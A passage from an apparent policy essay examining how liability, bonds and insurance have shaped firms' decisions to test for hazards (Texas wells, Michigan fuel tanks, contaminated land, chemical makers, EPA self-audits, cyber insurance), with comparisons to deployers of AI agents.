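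Pollution fell as well. The number of orphan wells left by departing companies dropped from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that this decline came from small drillers, while large ones hardly changed. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

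The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on departures because it relies on comparing the years before and after the law passed, without using the staggered renewal dates. Boomhower therefore also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which gave a smaller estimated fall in blowouts of 51%. The other rules that Texas changed around that time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the fall.

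The bond requirement made the industry cleaner because the firms it drove out had been among the worst polluters. A similar requirement might do less good for AI, because it would probably drive out deployers with little money, and nobody knows whether they run more dangerous agents than rich companies do.

A bond can also have an effect without covering the whole harm. At $2 a foot, the bond for an average Texas well came to $6,600, whereas NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of sealing a well today at $20,000 to $180,000. But a gap that large still gives owners a reason to pass the liability on. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that low-earning wells are especially likely to be transferred, and to end up with companies that also earn little. The new owners produce similar amounts but are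 less likely to seal the wells. Some states have begun to tie bond size to this risk. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of being orphaned, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

### Underground fuel tanks

The fullest evidence on insurance prices comes from petrol stations in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana. Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were made of single-walled steel, which rusts. A small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early to mid-1990s, but an unnoticed leak could spread until it forced a town to close its wells. Owners could reduce the danger by pressure-testing their tanks regularly, installing better sensors and equipment that slows corrosion, or replacing the steel tank with a fibreglass or double-walled one.

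Federal rules of 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Liability alone was unlikely to be enough, since a bad leak could cost more than a small station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, add that direct regulation was weak because agencies lacked the resources to monitor every firm.

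Station owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, and many states responded by setting up funds to pay for leaks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that these funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank and got most of their money from a tax on fuel. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank and a 30-year-old steel one. Owners therefore saved nothing on the fee by buying a safer tank, and they could have the state pay most of the bill if a tank leaked.

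By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund open. Michigan, where the public opposed another tax, closed its fund to new claims and required all owners to have private insurance from July 1995. Indiana's fund had enough money and continued unchanged. Yin and colleagues could therefore compare stations in Michigan with stations in two neighbouring states that had similar weather, the same federal rules and, until 1995, nearly identical funds.

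#### What private insurers charged

Private insurers charged according to the tank. These were three companies' yearly prices in 1997 for a station with three tanks:

| Tanks | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibreglass, installed 1997 | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| Coated steel, installed 1991 | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| Bare steel with corrosion equipment, installed 1985 | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
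| Bare steel without it, installed 1975 | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

Insurers also took past leaks into account. Zurich added 10–20% to the premium of a station that had already had one. By Zurich's 2004 prices, replacing three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks would cut the premium by about $3,300 in the first year. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing a $100,000 replacement one year early would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner with private insurance would therefore save money by replacing the tanks now, while one covered by a state fund would save money by waiting.

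Double walls also paid for themselves. They added $2,600 to $3,000 to the price of a tank and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for 5% interest.

#### How far leaks fell

Yin and colleagues followed about 236,000 tanks for 14 years. The table gives the average number of leaks reported each year per 100 stations and other sites with tanks, including closed ones.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
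|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks became rarer everywhere, as owners closed old tanks or upgraded them to meet a 1998 federal deadline. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs over that period.

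That estimate assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. Michigan started from a higher rate, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. Michigan would then have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites without private insurance, and the change would have prevented around 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200, which is still a substantial benefit. But Michigan also had older tanks, so the 1998 deadline might have forced out more tanks there anyway.

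Yin and colleagues doubt that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day, and regulators checked the ground whenever an owner closed or replaced a tank. An owner who hid a leak could also lose the insurance that would have paid for the cleanup.

Only one state changed its system, which is a harder problem because anything else peculiar to Michigan after 1995 could have affected the result. Yin and colleagues asked for studies of other states for this reason. Boomhower reports that Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance, which lends the result some support. Their study used yearly totals for whole states, so it provides little evidence about what individual owners did.

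#### What the owners changed

Private insurance did not make more stations close. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Yin and colleagues point out that an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year was too little to ruin a station that met the federal standards.

But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often, at a rate of 18 leaks per 100 active stations a year, compared with 10 for those that closed in Illinois. Michigan also closed its leakiest stations sooner. These differences in which stations closed, and when, account for about half of the extra fall in Michigan's leaks relative to Illinois.

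The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their yearly leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan, but only from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the Illinois stations kept about the same number. Tanks over 20 years old became 31% more common at the Illinois stations but no more common at the Michigan ones.

It is less clear whether owners tested more. Nobody systematically collected records of pressure tests or maintenance, so Yin and colleagues inferred what owners did from leaks and tank closures. Insurers offered discounts for better leak sensors and for hiring outside firms to monitor the tanks, and some owners probably accepted. But the premium depended mostly on the tank's age, material and construction, which an insurer could learn from installation records without a test.

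The law had also made it hard for firms to remain unaware of leaks. Every tank in the country had needed some form of leak detection since 1993, and inspectors found the required equipment on 91–95% of active tanks in all three states. The Michigan results are therefore good evidence that firms will remove a hazard when their premium is tied to it, but they are not evidence that firms will look for a hazard when they could choose not to.

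### How an AI agent differs from a fuel tank

Michigan's system worked under favourable conditions. Insurers could identify dangerous tanks and charged more to cover them, and compulsory cover meant that even a poor station could pay for a leak. Illinois had the same kinds of tanks and a fund to pay for the damage, but its flat fee gave owners no reason to replace a tank early. The plant operators in Akey and Appel's study knew their emissions in detail, and still polluted more once their parent companies no longer had to pay. In Texas the price depended more on the operator's finances and record than on the condition of each well, and much of the response came from weak firms leaving.

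An AI insurer would struggle to tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Steel rusts slowly and in a well-understood way, so a steel tank's age is a good guide to its condition. Age is a much weaker guide to the condition of an AI model, because a new version may remove one fault and introduce another.

People also agree about what counts as a leak, and an inspector can find the fuel in the soil afterward. If an AI lending agent wrongly refuses applicants, each refusal may look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only if the bank keeps records and someone studies them. Tank insurers could learn from many leaks, including well over 1,000 a year in Michigan alone in the early 1990s. Those leaks were also mostly independent, unlike failures of a shared AI model.

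An insurer could still check some of a deployer's safeguards as easily as a tank's age, such as whether the agent can pay refunds, up to what amount, and whether staff must approve them. A premium based on these facts would reward a lower refund limit, much as Michigan's premiums rewarded new tanks, but it would give the deployer no direct reason to test the agent.

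## Contaminated land and chemicals: evidence on whether firms investigate

Tank owners had to install leak detection, but firms that deal in old industrial land or make chemicals have often been free to choose whether to look for a hazard. Liability has given some of these firms a reason to investigate and others a reason not to, so their behaviour is the closest field evidence on how liability affects the decision to test.

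### Buyers who investigate before they pay

Under CERCLA, a company that buys a contaminated site can become liable for the cleanup even if somebody else dumped the waste decades earlier. Congress has made exceptions for buyers who made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. The most important protects a "bona fide prospective purchaser", who can knowingly buy contaminated land and still escape liability under CERCLA. Until Congress added this protection in 2002, buyers had to rely mainly on the older innocent landowner defence, which requires that the buyer did not know about the contamination and had no reason to know. A buyer who found waste and bought the land anyway therefore lost that defence.

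The Code of Federal Regulations' *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005) sets out the steps. The buyer needs a qualified environmental professional, such as a licensed engineer with three years of relevant experience. This person interviews owners and occupants, studies historical sources and government records, and visually inspects the site and neighbouring properties. Someone must also compare the price with what the land would be worth if it were clean, since a low price may indicate contamination. The buyer must complete the work within the year before the purchase, and do or update most of it within the last 180 days. The inquiry ends with a signed report on whether there are signs of contamination.

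This investigation is called a Phase I environmental site assessment. A buyer can comply by following a published industry standard, ASTM E1527-21, and typically pays a few thousand dollars. A Phase I involves no drilling. If it gives cause for concern, the buyer can commission a Phase II, in which contractors sample soil and groundwater for laboratory testing. That often costs tens of thousands of dollars, and more on a large site.

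The defence gives buyers a reason to pay for a Phase I even if they expect to learn nothing from it. Suppose a site has a 5% chance of needing a $1 million cleanup. Protection from that liability is worth $50,000 on average to a buyer that could pay for the cleanup, so a $4,000 assessment is a good purchase even if no result would stop the deal. In the models of testing, information had value only if it could change the firm's decision, but here the buyer gains legal protection from having investigated. EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005) also applied the procedure to state, local and tribal governments that spend certain federal grants on assessing old industrial sites. EPA warned that private buyers who skip the inquiries may be unable to claim the defence.

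Rewarding a defined test can also encourage buyers who want only the liability defence to do no more than the test requires. The federal rule makes sampling optional. If an assessor cannot tell what lies beneath an old workshop floor, they can record a "data gap", list the sources they consulted and comment on how much the gap matters, instead of sampling.

Stopping an investigation early is not always safe. The assessor must consider how obvious the contamination is and how easily an investigation could detect it, so ignoring a stained yard full of drums would be risky. *EPA Sets Standards for Buyers to Gain Exemption From Liability*, an article in the trade paper Banker & Tradesman, warns that just noting a gap may not satisfy a state's voluntary cleanup programme, and that a buyer who wants the state's protection may need samples. It also acknowledges that some buyers will decide the inquiries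 take more time and money than the deal allows.

Nobody appears to have measured how often buyers follow a Phase I with a Phase II, or how many would commission either without the defence. Lenders often want an assessment too, because they don't want a polluted site as collateral. The rule is therefore good evidence that lawmakers can turn a vague duty to investigate into a routine purchase, but it doesn't show how much extra contamination buyers find as a result.

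### Owners who leave the land alone

A company that already owns the site cannot back out if an investigation finds serious contamination. Suppose an old factory site would be worth $1 million if clean. Cleanup has an 80% chance of costing $200,000 and a 20% chance of costing $4 million. If the owner leaves the land empty and nobody else investigates, the owner earns nothing and pays nothing.

If the owner samples the soil and the result is good, it can sell the land for $800,000. If the result is bad and the authorities order a cleanup, it must spend $4 million to recover land worth $1 million. Sampling brings an average gain of $640,000 and an average loss of $600,000, for a net gain of $40,000. If the samples cost $50,000, the owner does better not to take them. It would pay for them if it could hide a bad result, because it would then have the chance of a sale without the risk of a cleanup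 order.

Resources' *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Industrial Real Estate Development* notes that known pollution need not make an old site less attractive than undeveloped land, because the price can fall to reflect it. If a site would be worth $1 million clean and everybody knows that the cleanup will cost $200,000, it sells for $800,000 and the buyer cleans it. Uncertainty makes such a sale harder, and so do cleanup costs greater than the value of the land.

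Joint and several liability is another obstacle to selling land, even when everyone agrees about the contamination. *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* (Chang and Sigman, 2007) gives four reasons why this rule may discourage sales of brownfields, which are potentially contaminated industrial land. All four arise because a sale may add a defendant to the government's lawsuit.

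Suppose a cleanup costs $1 million and the present owner has a 60% chance of losing in court, so the owner expects to pay $600,000. If the owner sells to a buyer who has an independent 60% chance of losing, the government recovers the full cost unless both win, which has a 16% probability. Together they now expect to pay $840,000. The sale adds $240,000 of expected liability, and changing the price can't remove it, because the price only divides the burden between them. A sale to a buyer who values the land at $200,000 more than the owner does would therefore not happen. Chang and Sigman add that an extra defendant may also help the government extract more in a settlement.

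A later test used the outcomes of federal Superfund cases. Chang and Sigman's *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* (2010) found that the government recovers a substantially larger share of its costs as the number of potentially responsible parties rises (summarised in NBER's *Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases*, 2010). This matters for testing because assessors usually investigate land when somebody wants to buy it, so liability that prevents a sale may also prevent the investigation. The purchaser's defence reduces this problem, since a buyer who qualifies for it does not add another party that the government can successfully sue.

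Sigman (2010), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, looked for these effects by comparing American cities in states with different liability rules. Joint and several liability was associated with lower industrial land prices and higher vacancy rates in central cities. Strict liability had no detectable effect on either. Buyers seem to receive some compensation, through lower prices, for the liability they take on, but the higher vacancy rates suggest that this is not always enough to make a sale worthwhile.

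But many contaminated sites sell. Howland (2010), in *The Private Market for Brownfield Properties*, found that private buyers in Baltimore paid less for polluted land and took on the cleanup themselves in some locations. About a third of the 144 sites in the study sold within two years, according to a summary by the Reason Foundation. Poor road access or awkward buildings can also keep an old site empty, so a vacant site doesn't prove that its owner fears contamination.

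None of these studies records whether anyone tested the soil. An owner might leave land idle because it fears a bad result, already knows the result, or would add a defendant by selling, and vacancy rates don't distinguish between these reasons. The evidence for avoidance is therefore stronger than the evidence for deliberate ignorance.

### Chemical makers and the burden of proof

A landowner can become liable once someone finds the contamination, but a chemical maker is usually liable only if the victim proves that the chemical caused the illness. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that this burden of proof makes it rational for manufacturers not to test.

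A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. To win damages, a victim generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the disease, which requires scientific studies. If the manufacturer has done none, the victim probably cannot afford them, and government laboratories test only a few chemicals a year. Wagner calls the manufacturer's resulting protection from liability "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does test may produce the evidence a victim needs to win, and a jury may add punitive damages if the company kept selling after a bad result. Some states protect firms whose testing matched the state of the art, but victims can often choose where to sue, and a court may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

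The burden of proof can change how much a test is worth to a company. Suppose a strictly liable company will earn $3 million from a chemical that has a 20% chance of causing $10 million of harm. If victims could always prove their case, testing the chemical and withdrawing it if it proved harmful would raise the company's expected profit from $1 million to $2.4 million, so the test would be worth $1.4 million.

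If victims of an untested chemical can prove their case only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $200,000 in damages and make $2.8 million. If it tests and victims' lawyers can obtain the result, it must withdraw a harmful chemical or face the full $10 million in damages. Its average profit then falls by $400,000 to $2.4 million, even if the test is free. In this example, testing pays only if victims would win more than 30% of the time without the company's evidence.

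Shavell's finding that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to become informed therefore depends on victims being able to prove what caused their harm. Wagner argues that Shavell was wrong to assume victims would have other sources of evidence. In the earlier examples, the retailer paid for all the harm it caused, whether or not it had tested, but it would not pay for harm that nobody could trace to it, even if it were legally liable.

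#### How little testing manufacturers did

Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to expose about three million animals and compare them with three million others. No manufacturer could reasonably do that. But a laboratory can screen a chemical for serious hazards with one or two short tests, and a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found that many chemicals lacked even this much. The survey estimated the share of chemicals with no toxicity information at all:

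| Type of chemical | No toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Regulators generally required tests before a company could sell a new drug or pesticide, but not for most other chemicals. Liability applied to all of them, yet the chemicals that companies made in large quantities, which could presumably injure more people, had been tested no more than those made in smaller quantities. This suggests that fear of damages was not producing much research.

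Companies might, however, have tested just as little without liability. Full testing was expensive, at $2–4 million for a cancer study in the mid-1990s, and customers rarely paid more for a tested product. Managers could also expect to have moved to another job before anyone fell ill. Wagner concedes that there was no way to prove that the legal rules caused the ignorance.

Wagner also studied 43 chemicals on a federal disclosure list. The number of patents that mentioned a chemical had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies on it, so commercial interest did not seem to lead to safety research. But the number of studies of human populations correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of published court opinions about injuries from the chemical. Wagner takes this as compelling evidence that research attracts lawsuits.

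That reading is too confident, because lawsuits also attract researchers. In Wagner's account of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a 1979 study suggesting a link to birth defects preceded a wave of claims, which led to more studies, and scientists eventually concluded that the drug was at most a weak cause. Long-term animal studies, which a manufacturer can run before selling anything, showed no correlation with lawsuits. Of the human studies for which Wagner had authors' addresses, 95% came from universities and research institutes, so the figures are weak evidence of what happened to companies that tested their own products.

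#### Companies that had warnings

Individual cases show more clearly how companies behaved. Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. It checked whether the tampons met their manufacturing specifications but did not study whether they contributed to infections. In 1980, the Centers for Disease Control investigated an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome, linked the disease to tampons and identified the bacterium responsible within weeks of starting its second study. In a case about DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, a jury found that tests on pregnant mice would have shown the manufacturers that it could cause cancer.

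A. H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, for almost three years before a manager wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how the womb affected the device. The company later examined 303 used strings from the device and found defects in all but 35, but a supervisor swore that the company had kept no written record. In Wagner's examples, firms often declined to test at first, then tested without leaving evidence as the warnings accumulated.

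Robins's ignorance did not protect it for long. Plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that a recall in 1974 would have cost about $50 million. By 1985, when it filed for bankruptcy, the company had spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills. Juries may also punish a failure to test when the evidence of causation is weak. In a Texas trial over Bendectin, jurors spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on anything else and awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. The judge halved the punitive award, and the Texas Supreme Court later rejected the whole verdict because the evidence of causation was too weak. A company following that case could have concluded either that testing protects it from angry juries or that it can avoid liability without testing if causation is hard to prove.

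Wagner limits the argument to harms that are delayed and have several possible causes. It may not hold when an injury is immediate, or when a rare disease can be traced to a single product. If a shop's AI agent tells a customer to run a gas heater in a closed caravan, the family can show the conversation to a court, so the shop gains little from never having tested the agent's safety advice. But a borrower rejected by a bank's AI system sees only one decision, and so lacks comparable evidence that the system is unfair.

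#### Could courts reward testing instead?

Wagner proposed that courts presume a chemical caused the victim's illness if its maker had not done minimal testing. The company could then avoid liability only by proving that the chemical was not the cause. A company that had done comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from suit. Firms would have a grace period of five to ten years to complete missing tests. In the example above, an untested chemical would cost the company as much under this presumption as if victims could always prove their case, so the test would again be worth $1.4 million.

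Pierce (1998), in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, accepted that liability deters testing but rejected Wagner's remedy. Pierce imagined a cancer patient who had drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. Each is 20 times as hazardous as the controversial pesticide Alar on a common measure that compares human exposure with the dose that harms rodents. Under Wagner's rule, the patient could sue both producers, and neither could prove that its drink was harmless.

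The case would then depend on whether the producers had tested enough. A simple bacterial test cost less than $10,000, the tests that regulators might require for an industrial chemical cost $300,000–700,000, and bringing a new drug to market cost an average of $231 million. Many courts had already held that even the tests required for drugs were insufficient. Pierce expected courts to often find adequate testing insufficient, which would raise prices and take useful products off the market.

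This is a serious objection to leaving the standard to juries, but a less serious one to the presumption itself. Wagner suggested that a panel of scientists define minimal testing, which until then would probably mean one or two short laboratory studies. The industry standard for a Phase I already does something similar for buyers of land. A short list of tests would be easier for a court to apply, but companies could stop at the end of the list, which is also the weakness of the Phase I.

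*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) returns to the problem with a different remedy, which builds on a proposal by the law professor Alexandra Lahav. Courts would use liability to make companies investigate the widespread harms they might be causing, as well as disclose what they already know. Courts could require this evidence without first deciding that the product was to blame. But somebody would still have to choose which companies to investigate and what studies they should do.

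### Firms that audit themselves

The EPA has tried rewarding firms that look for their own violations, rather than punishing those that don't. Under a policy adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a firm that finds, promptly reports and corrects its own violation can avoid all of the punitive part of the civil penalty if it found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and 75% of it otherwise. The EPA can still reclaim money the firm saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

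Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, modelled the problem such a policy has to solve, which is to give firms a reason both to comply and to check whether they are complying. If regulators can fine a firm for whatever an audit uncovers, it may prefer not to check. Lowering fines for everyone would make audits less risky for firms but also make violations cheaper. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that regulators could give firms both reasons by basing the fine on how hard the firm had looked. Because regulators usually can't observe that effort, Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered things regulators can see, including whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether it corrected it.

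Suppose a regulator waives the entire fine for firms that disclose their own violations. If a firm stays quiet, an inspector has a 10% chance of finding the violation, and would then impose a $100,000 fine and order the firm to correct it. A firm with a missing report that costs $2,000 to correct would lose an average of $10,200 by staying quiet, so it gains by disclosing the violation and spending the $2,000. A firm with a chimney filter that costs $2 million to replace would lose an average of $210,000 by staying quiet, so it gains by not disclosing. Even with the fine waived, firms gain by disclosing only violations that cost less than about $11,000 to correct.

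This may explain what Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) when they compared violations reported under the EPA's policy with those from its ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were mostly minor and often concerned paperwork. The comparison cannot show why. Firms that audit themselves may have few serious violations, may correct them without telling the EPA, or may avoid auditing the places where serious violations are likely.

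Later studies disagree about whether self-auditing improves compliance. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford's *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on Michigan factories' compliance with hazardous waste rules. The two studies measure different things, since a facility can audit itself without reporting what it finds. Firms also chose whether to audit or report, so those that reported violations may already have decided to improve.

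Leniency also seems to work better when firms expect an inspection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would make it worthwhile to report violations that cost up to $100,000 to correct, up from $11,000.

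### Conditions that favour looking

A deployer can be in several of these positions within a year. While choosing an AI agent, it is like a buyer of land, because it can reject a product that fails and a bad result costs it little more than the test. After launch, it is like an owner, because it may have to pay for whatever a test uncovers, although the agent, unlike contaminated soil, can be switched off.

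The chance that someone else will find the fault matters as much as the penalty for it. A shop whose customers can save the agent's answers will probably hear about its mistakes anyway, so it gains by finding them first. A bank whose rejected applicants cannot compare their treatment has less reason to look, and leniency alone would probably lead it to disclose only the problems that are cheap to correct. A legal defence for deployers that ran a defined set of tests would give the bank a reason to run them. But if those tests did not compare groups of applicants, the bank could qualify for the defence without finding out whether its system was unfair.

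## Cyber insurance: evidence on whether insurers reward security

Software is harder to judge from outside than a fuel tank, whose condition an insurer can estimate fairly well from its age. Insurers have been trying to judge it since they began selling cyber insurance in the mid-to-late 1990s. These policies cover a firm's own losses from hacking and computer failures, such as lost sales and the cost of restoring data, and usually also claims from people whose data leaked. Early cyber insurers had almost no claims history, attackers kept changing their methods, and many customers depended on the same few software companies. AI insurers face similar problems, so it matters whether cyber insurers learned to reward firms for finding and fixing their weaknesses.

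### How insurers price a cyber policy

A firm applying for cyber insurance first fills in a questionnaire about its business, data and security. According to the Stimson Center's *Market Incentives*, underwriters once took security professionals to inspect clients' sites, then relied on long questionnaires, and now use more streamlined ones. The underwriter typically looks up a base rate for a firm of that size and multiplies it by factors for the amount of cover, the industry, past claims and sometimes security.

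American insurers in the licensed market must file their forms and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 of these filings, made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Many were incomplete, but together the filings contained 34 different questionnaires and 69 different pricing formulas.

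Nineteen of the 69 formulas used a flat rate, in a few cases with an adjustment for broad hazard groups. Another 11 used factors such as the firm's size and industry but not its security. The remaining 39 also used the firm's answers to security questions.

Slides by Romanosky and colleagues reproduce some of the factors. Suppose the heater shop wants $5 million of cover and has an industry factor of 1.00. The base rate for a firm with less than $100 million in assets is $5,000, and $5 million of cover multiplies it by 2.987. One security factor depends on whether the firm has a written security policy and reviews it every year, and the table uses the middle of each range for it. The numbers may come from different insurers' filings, so they illustrate the method and are not one company's quotes.

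| Applicant | Yearly premium |
|---|---|
| The shop, with a written policy that it does not review | $14,935 |
| The same, but with $800 million in assets | $32,857 |
| The same, but in health care or education | $17,922 |
| The shop, with a written policy that it reviews every year | $12,695 |
| The shop, with no written policy | $17,175 |

Firm size affects the calculated premium most. The base rate rises ninefold between the smallest firms and those with nearly $100 billion in assets, while the highest industry factor is only 1.4 times the lowest. The security factor for having a written policy ranges from 0.80 to 1.20, and an insurer may multiply several security factors together, so security could matter more than industry. But the filings contain formulas, not the premiums customers paid, and the underwriter has some discretion within each range.

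The shop also gets its discount for having a security policy, regardless of what the policy says. Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers' questionnaires usually asked whether a firm had a security policy, but not what was in it. Insurers asked a lot about the amount and type of data a firm held, but little about its technology. In one question, an insurer asked how often the applicant ran scans or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the network, but not what the testers had found.

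Suppose penetration testing and repairs would cost the shop $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 million breach from 5% to 1%. An uninsured shop would save an average of $40,000 a year, more than the work would cost. If insurance covered all losses above the first $100,000, the shop would save only $4,000. Even the largest discount in the table, from $17,175 to $12,695, would raise its total saving to only $8,480, well below the $30,000 cost. Michigan's tank owners could save more in premiums than they spent replacing an old tank early, because their insurers' prices followed the hazard more closely.

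For one of its security factors, the insurer asked applicants whether they reviewed the latest independent risk assessment of the outside company that ran their systems. A similar question could encourage AI deployers to read their model developer's evaluations, but it would not make them test the model in their own business.

Insurers could hardly have priced security precisely, because they did not know how much it reduced losses. In 56 of the filings, they explained to regulators how they had set their rates. Some had used industry surveys, while others had copied competitors or adapted prices from other kinds of insurance. One insurer told them "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Another estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money.

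### The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021

Claims for ransomware, which criminals use to lock a firm's files until it pays them, rose suddenly in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that insurers had not anticipated the rise and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers had concentrated on data breaches, the incidents they knew most about, but the number of customer records a factory holds does not show how much it would lose if criminals locked its computers.

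GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Cyber Insurance* (2021) that prices rose 10–30% in late 2020 and that insurers lowered limits on cover for some customers. US cyber premiums reached $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2019 figure, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023). That total excludes the specialist market for unusual risks. Some of the growth came from new customers. The share of one large broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020.

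Insurers also began to demand particular safeguards. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers' nervousness with making it standard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers often refuse to cover firms without it.

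An insurer can persuade a firm to adopt a safeguard by refusing cover, even if the firm would ignore a discount. If the safeguard costs the shop $10,000 a year and earns it a $2,000 discount, the shop will probably go without. But if no insurer will cover the shop without the safeguard, and the policy is worth $15,000 more to the shop than the premium, the shop will install it. Even then, it may protect only some accounts, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that questionnaires often miss such details. The shop also gains nothing from the insurer by looking for weaknesses that the questionnaire doesn't mention.

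It is hard to tell how much the new safeguards reduced losses. Trout reports that loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to earlier levels. But raising prices also lowers the ratio. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $70 million has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and pays the same claims, the ratio drops to 35%, although its customers are no more secure.

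Later prices are more encouraging. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that global premiums grew by 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, or 15% after adjusting for changes in rates. This implies that rates fell by about a fifth in three years, which insurers would have found hard to afford if their customers had remained as vulnerable as before. However, insurers may also have accepted lower profits or excluded more losses, and criminals may have changed their targets. Insurers across the market tightened their requirements at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group like Indiana, which kept its old system of tank insurance.

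Trout attributes the surge in claims mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when a sudden move to remote work left many networks exposed. If so, claims might have fallen afterwards even without better security. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, so remote work cannot explain all of it.

Some large organisations still lacked multi-factor authentication years later. Pain and Romanosky cite six breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people. Multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them.

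#### Who buys cyber insurance now

The global cyber insurance market was worth about $16 billion a year by 2025. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue buy cyber insurance, compared with 10–20% of those with $10–100 million and 5–10% of those with less. Insurers' demands therefore have no direct effect on most small firms.

These figures also cast doubt on CSIS's claim that, for many businesses, an uninsured activity is effectively prohibited. Most small firms use computers without cyber insurance. A deployer might be more cautious about using an AI agent uninsured, because an agent is usually easier to give up than computers, and because many cyber losses fall on the firm itself rather than on people who might sue it.

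Firms that buy cyber insurance often make little use of the preventive services that come with it. Pain and Romanosky, in a study published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, give several reasons, including a fear that sharing information with the insurer will affect future prices and cover. Because of this classification risk, a shop may decline a security scan it has already paid for through its policy, since the insurer would see the result.

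### Why investigators leave no report

Insurers ought to learn something from each breach about which safeguards work. The victim commonly hires forensic investigators, who work out how the attackers got in and can recommend repairs. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including investigators, lawyers, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often keep the investigators' findings from both the victim's staff and its insurer.

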